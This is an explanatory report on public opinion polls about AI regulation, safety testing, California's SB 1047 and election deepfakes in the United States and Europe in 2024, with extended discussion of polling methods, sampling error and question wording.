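# Public opinion polls on AI risk in the United States and Europe, January to June 2024

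## The events, the pollsters and how to read their figures

Pollsters have asked about artificial intelligence for years, but they began doing so regularly only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first half of 2024 they asked people in the United States and Europe whether governments should regulate AI, whether companies should have to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) before releasing them, whether faked recordings would distort that year's elections, and whether AI might one day wipe out humanity. The answers vary a good deal from poll to poll, and much of the variation comes from who answered, how the pollster worded the question and what was in the news that week.

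### January to June 2024

These are the events that pollsters wrote questions about, or that respondents may have had in mind when they answered:

- 21 January: Thousands of New Hampshire residents received a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's told them that their vote mattered in November, "not this Tuesday", the day of the state's presidential primary. The New Hampshire Department of Justice, in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), said the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. That made it a deepfake: an AI-made image, recording or video of a person saying or doing what they did not. In May the department announced the indictment of a political consultant in *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). A jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025.
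- 13 March: The European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.
- 15 May: A bipartisan group of US senators led by Chuck Schumer published a "roadmap" for AI policy. It called for large sums for research and left the writing of any rules to committees.
- 17 May: News organisations reported that OpenAI had broken up its "superalignment" team, less than a year after creating it to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The team's two leaders had just left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had lost out to products.
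- 21 May: The governments of the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval, which the Council of the EU announced in *AI Act* (2024). On the same day California's Senate passed SB 1047, a bill on safety tests for the costliest AI models, and sent it to the lower house. The legislature passed it in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.
- 6 to 9 June: EU citizens elected a new European Parliament.

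The US presidential campaign ran throughout this period. Biden stayed in the race until July, so polls from these months show him as Donald Trump's opponent.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A model is presumed to belong to this group if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train.

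These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The rules for certain high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

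Europeans asked about AI regulation in April 2024 could have been thinking of an actual law, though probably few knew much about it. The United States had no comparable federal law.

### Who did the polling

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation in Washington that takes no policy positions, uses a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, describes the procedure in Pew's *Q&A*. Pew picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post. Nobody can volunteer for the panel, and those who join after being contacted can answer by web or phone. The method is slow and expensive, and Pew rarely has figures within days of a news event.

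YouGov, a commercial firm founded in Britain, keeps an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. It uses a method called matching to make its samples roughly representative of the country. It builds a target list of people with the population's mix of age, sex, race and education, then looks in the panel for the closest available person to each one. Two people who match on all of these can still differ in ways the firm does not measure, such as how much time they spend online, which could well affect what they think of AI.

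Pew has an interest in defending its costly method, but Kennedy grants that opt-in polls can come close to probability polls on a broad question put to all adults. They go wrong with young adults and with rare beliefs and behaviours, partly because some panellists click through surveys for the reward and tend to say "yes" to whatever comes up. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, cites a Pew finding that 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers of this kind. An opt-in result of 70% can still be broadly right despite such answers, but they might account for nearly all of a 5% result for some startling belief about AI.

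Ipsos, a market research company based in Paris, asks people in 32 countries the same questions online, so its results are useful for comparing Americans with Europeans. Translation can distort the comparison, as can people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey contains, which is stronger in some countries than in others.

Eurobarometer is the European Commission's own survey series, and most of its interviews are conducted face to face. This method reaches people who would never join an online panel, though some may give an interviewer in their home the more respectable answer. The spring 2024 round, which the German data archive GESIS documents in *Eurobarometer 101.4*, included questions on AI and the future of work. The polling company Verian carried it out for the Commission's employment department, which helps explain the topic. The Commission had also proposed the AI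 Act, so it had a stake in the results when its surveys asked about rules for AI.

Several university centres also polled people about AI, including Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in North Carolina. These centres usually hire a commercial firm to do the interviews, so readers can't tell the type of sample from the university's name.

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) to press for policies against catastrophic risks from AI, and it polls as part of that work. The mission statement at the foot of AIPI's *New Poll*, on a survey of 15 January 2024, says that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill the gap. It describes the core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, so AIPI hoped for a particular result before it polled.

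AIPI's stake in the results affects which questions it asks and which results it puts in the headline, but does not make its figures false. A pollster can put a fair question to a decent sample for partisan reasons, and AIPI publishes its toplines, the list of exact questions and overall percentages, so anyone can check the wording. Dreksler and colleagues advise readers to watch for selective publication wherever a sponsor has a stake, and to read the questions before the press release. AIPI openly acknowledges that AI had low salience, meaning it mattered less to voters than other issues did, although this is awkward for the group.

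### Sampling error, with an example

Suppose 40% of a country's adults have a university degree, but graduates answer surveys more readily and make up half of a pollster's sample of 1,000 adults. If 60% of the graduates and 80% of the others favour a new rule on AI, the raw result is 70% in favour.

The pollster can correct for the surplus of graduates by weighting. Each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person (40 divided by 50) and each non-graduate as 1.2 (60 divided by 50), and support rises to 72%. Real polls weight on several characteristics at once in the same way. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the pollster has not measured. If the non-graduates who joined the panel are keener on technology than those who stayed away, counting them more heavily increases the error.

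Chance adds its own error. The margin of error is the range within which chance alone may move a poll's figure, and pollsters usually calculate it as

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if the pollster drew a great many samples in the same way, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin. For 1,000 people that comes to 0.031, or about 3 points either way.

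Smaller groups have wider margins. If 250 of the 1,000 are independents, the margin for independents alone is about 6 points. Comparing two polls also widens the margin, because both contain error. A change of less than about 4 points between two separate polls of 1,000 people could easily be chance. Weighting widens the margin too, because people who count for more than one add noise. The effect is tiny in the example above, but it can be large. AIPI's January poll had 1,021 respondents. The simple formula gives a margin of 3.1 points for that number, but AIPI reported 5.1, the margin of a random sample of about 370 people. Heavy weighting would explain the difference, though AIPI gave no reason for it in its release. If weighting is the reason, AIPI was more candid than pollsters who print the simple figure.

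The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so for an opt-in panel the margin is a rough convention. For every poll, the margin also leaves out errors from question wording, which are often bigger than 3 points on a subject as unfamiliar as AI.

### What the wording does

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of the options offered, with no "don't know". In AIPI's January poll, 73% said AI would become a more important political issue for them and 27% said it would become less important. These figures add up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as expecting its importance to stay about the same, which is surely a common view. The same poll also asked whether respondents trusted Biden or Trump more on AI, and let them say they were not sure. That was the most common answer, at 36%.

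Some people say "don't know" to save effort, and forcing them to choose reveals a leaning that is real but weak. However, the resulting percentage lumps weak leanings together with firm convictions. Polls can also mislead when they offer no middle option or when reports omit it. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43%, the largest group, thought the two were about equal. Without the 43%, the other figures suggest a public twice as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

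An informed question gives respondents facts or arguments before asking their view. Pollsters have good reason to use one for a subject like SB 1047, which most people had never heard of, because many would be guessing without a description. But the results then show the views of people who have just read the pollster's text, which the public at large has not. Dreksler and colleagues warn that others later cite such results without mentioning the text. Answer options can also contain arguments. AIPI's January poll offered a choice between a candidate who would regulate AI because its risks are so large and one who would leave it alone because its economic benefits could be so significant. Giving a reason for both positions is fairer than giving one for only one of them, but respondents are still choosing between two ready-made positions with the reasons already attached.

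People may also picture different things when they hear "AI", such as a chatbot, a face-recognition camera or a machine out of science fiction. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed with a statement from an Ipsos survey that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had judged AI by its use to them personally, and of these 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

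The interviews cannot show that what people had in mind determined their answers, as Second Raven concludes. Nobody assigned respondents to think about society, and people who already disliked AI may have given social reasons only when the interviewer asked them to explain. Settling the matter would take an experiment that varied the prompt at random. Second Raven's overall result, 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing, was also far from the near tie that Ipsos found with the same statement that year. Still, the gap between the two groups is large, and a question about "products and services" is clearly more likely to make people think of their own phones than a question about AI's dangers is.

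### Gaps in the record

Dreksler and colleagues used a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, with about 1,800 questions on AI. Among the studies whose sampling method they could identify, 18% used a probability sample, 39% used an online sample with some effort to make it representative, and 43% used an online sample with no such effort. Only 11% of questions offered a "don't know" option. These percentages describe academic research more than the polls that newspapers report, since 92% of the public opinion surveys behind them came from academic publications. Commercial pollsters routinely weight their results.

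Changes in opinion are hard to follow mainly because there are few tracking studies, which put the same questions to comparable samples at regular intervals. Dreksler and colleagues, writing in January 2025, knew of none devoted to AI in the United States. Germany had a monthly survey of 1,000 people from 2020 to 2024, and Britain's Office for National Statistics had begun asking about AI every two weeks. Elsewhere, evidence of change comes mostly from single questions that pollsters happened to repeat, including a few from Pew and YouGov. Eurobarometer's questions on AI and work partly repeat a round from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when "AI" would have meant something rather different to respondents.

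## Support for regulation and for safety tests of advanced models

In early 2024, pollsters asked Americans whether government should have any rules for AI, whether companies should have to test a frontier model before releasing it, and whether AI development should slow down. Headlines tended to group all three together as support for "regulating AI". Most polls found majorities for all three. Majorities still supported rules and tests in nearly every poll that presented arguments from both sides. Support for slowing AI was much less firm, and fell from 83% to 50% between two questions in the same poll.

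### Government rules in general

AIPI usually asked respondents to choose between two opposing positions. In its January poll, 76% preferred a candidate who would regulate AI and 24% a candidate who would take a hands-off approach. In the same poll, 65% said government should regulate AI and 35% said companies should regulate themselves, while 77% wanted government to do more and 23% wanted it to do less. Therefore, at least 12% of the sample said both that companies should regulate themselves and that government should do more to regulate AI. These people were probably uneasy about AI in general and had no settled view on who should deal with it.

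YouGov polled 1,043 US adult citizens on 19 to 21 March, apparently not for a client, and gave them more ways to answer than AIPI did. In YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), 58% wanted more regulation of the technology industry, 20% wanted no change, 8% wanted less and 14% were not sure. On a question closer to AI, 60% wanted Congress to regulate algorithms that make high-stakes decisions, such as those on hiring and mortgages, and 18% were opposed. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% chose government not going far enough in regulating AI and 21% chose it going too far. About 60% is therefore a better estimate of the share of Americans who wanted more rules than the three-quarters found by AIPI's forced-choice questions.

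Despite public support for regulation, only 26% of YouGov's respondents had much confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 28% had much confidence that companies would develop it responsibly.

AIPI also polled Americans about the EU's AI Act on 13 December 2023, days after EU negotiators had agreed on the law's main points. It described the Act, including the testing requirements for general-purpose models, to 1,222 US adults. *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reports that 48% said the EU should pass the law, 13% said it should not, and about four in ten took neither side. When AIPI asked about similar rules for the United States, which it presented as putting safety before speed, 64% supported them.

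### Safety tests before release

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI)'s *American Voters Support Liability For Companies That Produce Political Deepfakes* reports a 12 February poll of 1,103 voters, 79% of whom wanted companies to test models before release to make sure that nobody could use them to create viruses. Two months earlier, 67% had supported testing all AI models for use in biological weapons. The 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might be due to the wording. The December question covered every model, and in February AIPI had told respondents about an OpenAI study of whether its models could help bioterrorists.

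The AI Policy Institute polled 1,089 registered voters on 18 May, the day after news organisations reported the break-up of OpenAI's superalignment team. It showed them videos of GPT-4o, OpenAI's new talking model, and told them about the break-up and Jan Leike's complaint. After this, 77% said government should mandate safety tests and not leave testing to the companies (*Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch*). The bad news about OpenAI may not have made much difference, since the figure in February was 79%.

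The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, a poll of 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June. The poll described four approaches to AI policy, ranging from a pause to free development. In it, 80% preferred requiring a government board to certify that a company had dealt with extreme risks before the company could release a new model, and 24% preferred letting companies regulate themselves and face prosecution if people used their models for illegal activity.

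The 80% and 24% shares add up to 104%, which is impossible if each person picked one of four approaches, and AIPI did not explain this in its release. It may have asked people to choose between two approaches at a time, as it did with very similar options in 2026, in which case the two shares would come from different pairings. Getting 80% against a single unpopular alternative is a much weaker result than getting 80% against three.

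AIPI's poll of 1,114 people on 25 and 26 March is more informative about trade-offs. It described "dual-use" models, which can do both useful and harmful things, and asked whether companies should never develop them, develop them slowly under regulation, or develop them freely. These are the results in AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*:

| The model could… | …but also | Never | Slowly, regulated | Freely |
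|---|---|---|---|---|
| do medical research | help create biological weapons | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| protect computers | launch cyberattacks | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| write elegantly | send scam emails | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| make films | fake videos of public figures | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| make beautiful art | produce child pornography | 63% | 32% | 5% |

Very few people chose free development. Respondents were much more willing to ban a model that could write well and send scam emails than one that could aid medical research and help make biological weapons, presumably because they valued medical research more than good writing. Their answers depended on the benefit at least as much as on the size of the danger. Half of them wanted nobody ever to develop the model that could write well and send scams, which is hard to read as a considered view on policy because ChatGPT, released 16 months earlier, could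 already write well.

### The Maryland survey

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people on a proposal, shows them arguments for and against it, and asks how convincing each argument is before asking for their verdict. Experts on both sides review the text beforehand. From 16 to 23 February 2024, it surveyed 3,610 registered voters from an opt-in panel about testing AI programs before they go into use.

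In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), between 81% and 87% of respondents found each of the five arguments for the proposal convincing. Between 49% and 66% found the arguments against it convincing, the most persuasive being that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. After considering the arguments on both sides, 80.5% favoured the proposal and 19.3% opposed it.

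Respondents also rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". About 70% gave it 6 or more, so at least one in ten favoured the proposal but rated it 5 or lower.

The 81% supported testing programs that decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare benefit or insurance cover for medical treatment. The tests would check for bias, lawbreaking and weak data protection. Reports sometimes cite the figure as support for testing advanced AI in general, but the proposal would not cover a frontier model that could help someone make a virus unless somebody used it to make these decisions. The closest question to general testing of advanced AI was about an international agency to set standards for large-scale AI projects and inspect them, which 77% favoured according to the Program for Public Consultation. In the survey, a large majority still supported testing the decision-making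 programs after considering serious counterarguments.

### Slowing AI down

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published toplines for a poll of 1,053 people on 3 May without printing the year. It was almost certainly 2024, because AIPI weighted the sample to the 2020 election and 64% supported a ban on exporting powerful models, close to the 63% in June 2024. *AIPI Survey* contains two questions on the pace of AI.

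When asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, with no other option, 83% of respondents chose slower. On a separate question, half agreed that it would be good if AI progress was "stopped or significantly slowed", 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure.

The same people answered both questions, so sampling cannot explain the difference. At least 33% of the sample chose "slower" without agreeing that a stop or a significant slowdown would be good. Some of them presumably wanted a mild slowdown. Others may have been content with the current pace, or had no opinion, and found "slower" the less objectionable of the two answers. The 50% may be a little high because people tend to agree with survey statements.

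The forced choice also concealed a party difference. In that question, 90% of Republicans, 82% of Democrats and 80% of independents chose "slower". But 76% of Republicans agreed with stopping or significantly slowing AI, compared with 43% of Democrats and 35% of independents. The 33-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is too wide to be due to chance.

The AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 registered voters in 2023, and 72% preferred to slow AI development, according to *Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation* (2023).

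In late June 2024, AIPI polled 1,040 people on the usual objection to slowing AI development, that China would get ahead, and gave the results to TIME. 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, AIPI described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people worried about China could also choose it.

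A conservative group had asked about the same trade-off in May and found that opinions shifted much more. McLaughlin & Associates polled 2,000 registered voters online on 11 to 14 May for America's New Majority Project, together with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports that 66% at first preferred policies that limit AI development and 19% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. The pollster then said that slowing down could make China the world leader in AI, asked which was the greater risk, and asked how far people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement. When it repeated the original question, support for limits fell to 50% and support for speed rose to 33%.

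Repeating a question after presenting an argument encourages some people to change their answer. Even so, about one voter in six stopped supporting limits after a few sentences about China, and limits still led by 17 points. AIPI's 75% looks more robust in light of a Fox News poll from December 2025 that also offered two options. In that poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

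### SB 1047 in six polls

California's SB 1047 is the best test in this period of how question wording affects poll results, because supporters and opponents of the bill both polled on it within a few months.

In David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% supported a bill described as requiring companies developing the most powerful AI to test it and add "reasonable safeguards" if it could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The description mentioned no costs or objections. The firm interviewed 800 likely voters by phone and online from 18 to 22 May, choosing them from the state's voter file, which gives a better sample than an opt-in panel. According to The American Prospect, the client was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill.

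The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 59% support for California's SB1047 and 20% opposition in its first poll on the bill, which included opponents' arguments that it would create red tape, drive companies out of California and hurt small developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised the poll on 23 July. In the full results on the Future of Life Institute's website, support for separate parts of the bill ranged from 53% for a new state office to oversee developers to 74% for safety measures against hazardous capabilities. AIPI polled again on 4 and 5 August, and its *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* reports 65% support and 25% opposition.

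The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, then promoted a poll of 1,005 likely voters that the firm Bold Decision had conducted on 9 to 12 August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found that 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Respondents had first read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would set up an agency to determine how AI models can be developed, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". The question did not mention safety. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have affected only startups that could spend that much on a model. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the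 bill.

Critics had also accused the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) of slanting its questions. Dean Ball of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, a sceptic of AI regulation, wrote a new set with AIPI's director, and AIPI put them to 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. The main question described SB 1047 as creating a state board and allowing civil suits, and included opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

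| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Support | Oppose | Neutral, not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI | July | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Rosenblatt (Bold Decision) | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI, cited by The American Prospect | late August | 70% | – | – |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 62% | 25% | 13% |

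Among people who took a side, the share in favour was 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% in September. The rise from 59% to 65% in AIPI's headline figure therefore came from fewer people saying they were unsure, rather than from a real shift in opinion towards the bill.

The joint poll largely rebuts the charge that AIPI's wording produced its majority, since support barely changed when Ball, a critic, helped write the question. It does not settle how firm that support was. When AIPI and Ball listed prominent people and groups on each side and summarised their reasons, the margin shrank from 37 points to 15, with 48% siding with the supporters and 33% with opponents such as Nancy Pelosi. An actual campaign over the bill would have looked more like that question, with some of the Chamber's language added. Ball's involvement also did not change the sample, which AIPI again drew from online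 panels.

Californians were also less decided about who should make the rules. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level and 25% said the state level. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted only federal rules. These results are compatible, since someone can prefer a federal law but want a state law until one passes.

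### Party and salience

In AIPI's January poll, 32% of respondents trusted Biden more on AI and 29% trusted Trump more, a difference within the margin of error.

Democrats generally supported regulation more than Republicans did, but a majority of Republicans usually supported it too. The Maryland proposal for tests had the support of 88% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, and in AIPI's June poll 84% and 76% supported certification. The gap was wider in YouGov's question about regulating the technology industry in general, where 70% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Republican support for SB 1047 was 73% with Binder's one-sided description and 44% in AIPI's July poll, where respondents also read about red tape. Democratic support differed less, at 82% and 71%. The apparent agreement between the parties was therefore partly due to questions that mentioned safety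 but not the possible drawbacks of regulation.

It is harder to show that these issues mattered to voters. In the 3 May poll, 37% called AI regulation extremely important and another 37% somewhat important, but it is easy to call an issue important without having to weigh it against prices or immigration. AIPI asked a tougher question in its July poll in California, about how people would react if their state representative supported SB 1047. Of the respondents, 47% said it would make no difference to their vote, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for the representative and 16% less likely. The actual effect on votes would probably be smaller, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about the bill.

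### The figures in 2025 and 2026

Support for testing has hardly changed where pollsters have repeated a question. When the Maryland researchers surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, 79% favoured tests for decision-making programs, compared with 81% in 2024. Republican support rose from 76% to 84% and Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 2025 sample came from different panels and included people not registered to vote, so the party shifts may not be real.

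On the pace of AI, pollsters now commonly offer a middle option:

- Pew, February 2026: 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, with 16% not sure (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)).
- AP-NORC, published in October 2026: 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, as reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

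These figures do not show that the public had become less concerned since AIPI's 83% in May 2024, because AIPI's respondents could not answer that the pace was about right. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Nearly two-thirds of Americans said in a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that government had done too little to regulate AI, the Miami Herald reported. The center reported that 53% of Republicans and 43% of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive held this view. The issue also seems to have become more important to voters. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the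 federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent. Still, few Americans in the AP-NORC poll gave either party an advantage on AI.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) now tests the effect of its wording more openly. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and 71% supported mandatory testing before release when asked about it on its own. Given a choice between required and voluntary government review of new models, 65% wanted it required. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards.

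## Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In early 2024, pollsters asked people how much deepfakes worried them, whether they expected deepfakes to affect an election, whether they thought they could spot them, and whether they wanted bans or legal liability. These are separate questions, because someone can worry about deepfakes without expecting them to change a result, or want a ban while feeling sure of recognising them.

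### Worry about faked media

Working with the campaign group Accountable Tech, the progressive polling organisation Data for Progress surveyed 1,225 likely US voters online from 2 to 5 February. It explained what a deepfake is, then asked how concerned they were about deepfakes of candidates and political figures in the November election. Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024) gives the full results: 47% were very concerned, 33% somewhat, 15% only a little and 5% not at all. Concern barely differed by party. *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Fairclough and Blank, reports that 82% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 79% of Republicans were concerned.

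The fake Biden call in New Hampshire and a wave of sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had been in the news in January. "Somewhat concerned" is also an easy answer to give right after reading about something alarming, so the 47% is better evidence of real worry than the combined 80%.

Much of the worry was probably about disinformation in general. From 21 to 23 February, Ipsos asked an online quota sample of 1,000 French adults about the coming European elections, without mentioning AI. *L'impact de la désinformation sur les élections européennes* (Ipsos, March 2024) reports that 72% were worried about attempts to sway voters with disinformation on social media, and 64% about such attempts in newspapers and on television. Only 27% were very worried about social media, well below the American figure of 47%, but the countries and the questions differ too much to attribute the gap to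 AI.

Headlines sometimes mentioned AI when the poll result was about something else. An example from later in 2024 is IE University's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. The 67% feared that hackers could alter election results, which hackers could do without AI.

### Expecting AI to affect the result

Elon University polled 1,020 US adults from 19 to 21 April. According to Elon University's *New survey finds most Americans expect AI abuses will affect 2024 election*, 78% expected AI abuses to affect the outcome of the presidential election. Nobody answered a question in those words. Elon asked how likely three abuses were and counted everyone who called at least one of them very or somewhat likely:

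- 73% for the use of AI to manipulate social media, for example through fake accounts, to influence the outcome
- 70% for AI-made fake information, video and audio affecting the election
- 62% for the targeted use of AI to convince some people not to vote.

Mostly the same people answered "likely" to each of the three items. Overall, 78% of respondents answered "likely" to at least one, only 5 points above the figure for the highest single item. If the answers had been unrelated, about 97% would have done so (1 − 0.27 × 0.30 × 0.38). For every 100 respondents, those 78 people gave 205 "likely" answers. Two answers each would make 156, so at least 49 people must have answered "likely" to all three. Elon put the share who did so at more than half.

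The headline figure is a fair summary of a widespread suspicion, but it may include people who thought it likely that someone would try to use AI to influence the outcome and still expected the attempt to fail. When Elon University asked whether AI would hurt or help the coming election, 39% said hurt, 5% said help and 37% were not sure. The share who said hurt was half the headline figure.

More than 30% of respondents to IE University's survey of over 3,000 people in ten European countries believed that AI had already influenced how they voted (Euronews, 2024). Some of them may have been thinking of the software that selects posts for social media feeds rather than deepfakes.

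### Confidence in spotting fakes

In a survey of 1,231 likely voters on 31 January and 1 February, Data for Progress asked whether people could tell if AI had generated an image, video or audio clip. 11% said yes, 30% said no and 50% said it would depend. Elon University asked about each medium separately and found that 52% were not confident they could detect faked audio, 47% faked video and 45% faked photos. About seven in ten were not confident that most other voters could detect fakes.

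In the Ipsos survey, 74% of French respondents thought they could tell true from false information on social media, but only 32% thought the French in general could. This confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, at least for written claims. Ipsos showed respondents a list of false claims, on subjects such as vaccines and the moon landings, and asked which were true. Of those who believed at least one, 72% were confident in their own judgement, compared with 77% of those who believed none. People under 35 were more confident than those aged 60 and over (84% against 60%), but similar shares of the two groups believed at least one false claim (68% and 66%).

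There is less evidence on how well people recognised AI fakes. *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024) cites a 2023 German study in which 8% of participants could identify a realistic picture of a nonexistent person as AI-made.

### Trust in chatbots' election information

Pew asked its probability panel about ChatGPT from 7 to 11 February. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 142 Internet Topline* (2024) has these answers from 10,133 adults on how far they trusted its information about the presidential election:

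| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 2% |
| Some | 10% |
| Not too much | 18% |
| None at all | 20% |
| Not sure | 15% |
| Had heard nothing about ChatGPT | 34% |

The 38% of adults with little or no trust made up about 58% of those who had heard of ChatGPT. Few of them were speaking from experience, since in the half of the sample that Pew asked, 2% had ever used ChatGPT to get information about the election.

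Their distrust was still reasonable. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite a test from the same month in which five AI models often gave inaccurate or misleading answers to questions about the US election.

Some of the distrust was partisan. In Elon University's April poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think AI systems were biased against Republicans, by 36% to 15%, but also more likely to think they were biased against Democrats, by 23% to 14%. Many of these Republicans were probably expressing a general dislike of AI.

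### Bans, labels and liability

The AI Policy Institute's 12 February poll is useful as a test of wording, because it asked about the legal liability of AI companies in several ways. AIPI reported these results:

| Who or what | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding companies liable if people use their models to make fake political content | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| A law making companies liable for political deepfakes | 70% | 13% | 17% |
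| Holding ElevenLabs liable for the New Hampshire call | 66% | 14% | 20% |

Support for holding companies responsible for misuse was 18 points lower in the case of ElevenLabs, whose voice-cloning model was used to make the call, than as a general principle. Opposition was 10 points higher, and the share taking neither side was 8 points higher. It is easier to agree that companies in general should answer for misuse than to blame a particular firm for what one customer did.

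AIPI overstated this result in the opening paragraph of its release, writing that more than 80% of voters would hold ElevenLabs liable. The list of results further down gives 66%. AIPI may have confused that figure with the 84%.

Support for other remedies was about as high. In the same poll, 75% wanted it to be illegal to use deepfakes to influence elections, and 81% approved of a new ban by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, on AI-made voices in robocalls. In the Maryland survey, which presented arguments on both sides, 84% favoured banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements. According to Fairclough and Blank, 83% wanted to require AI companies to label content used to influence an election. In Elon University's poll, 93% wanted some penalty for candidates who "maliciously and intentionally" fake or alter recordings or photos, and 46% chose removal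 from office. None of these results shows which remedy people would choose if they could have only one.

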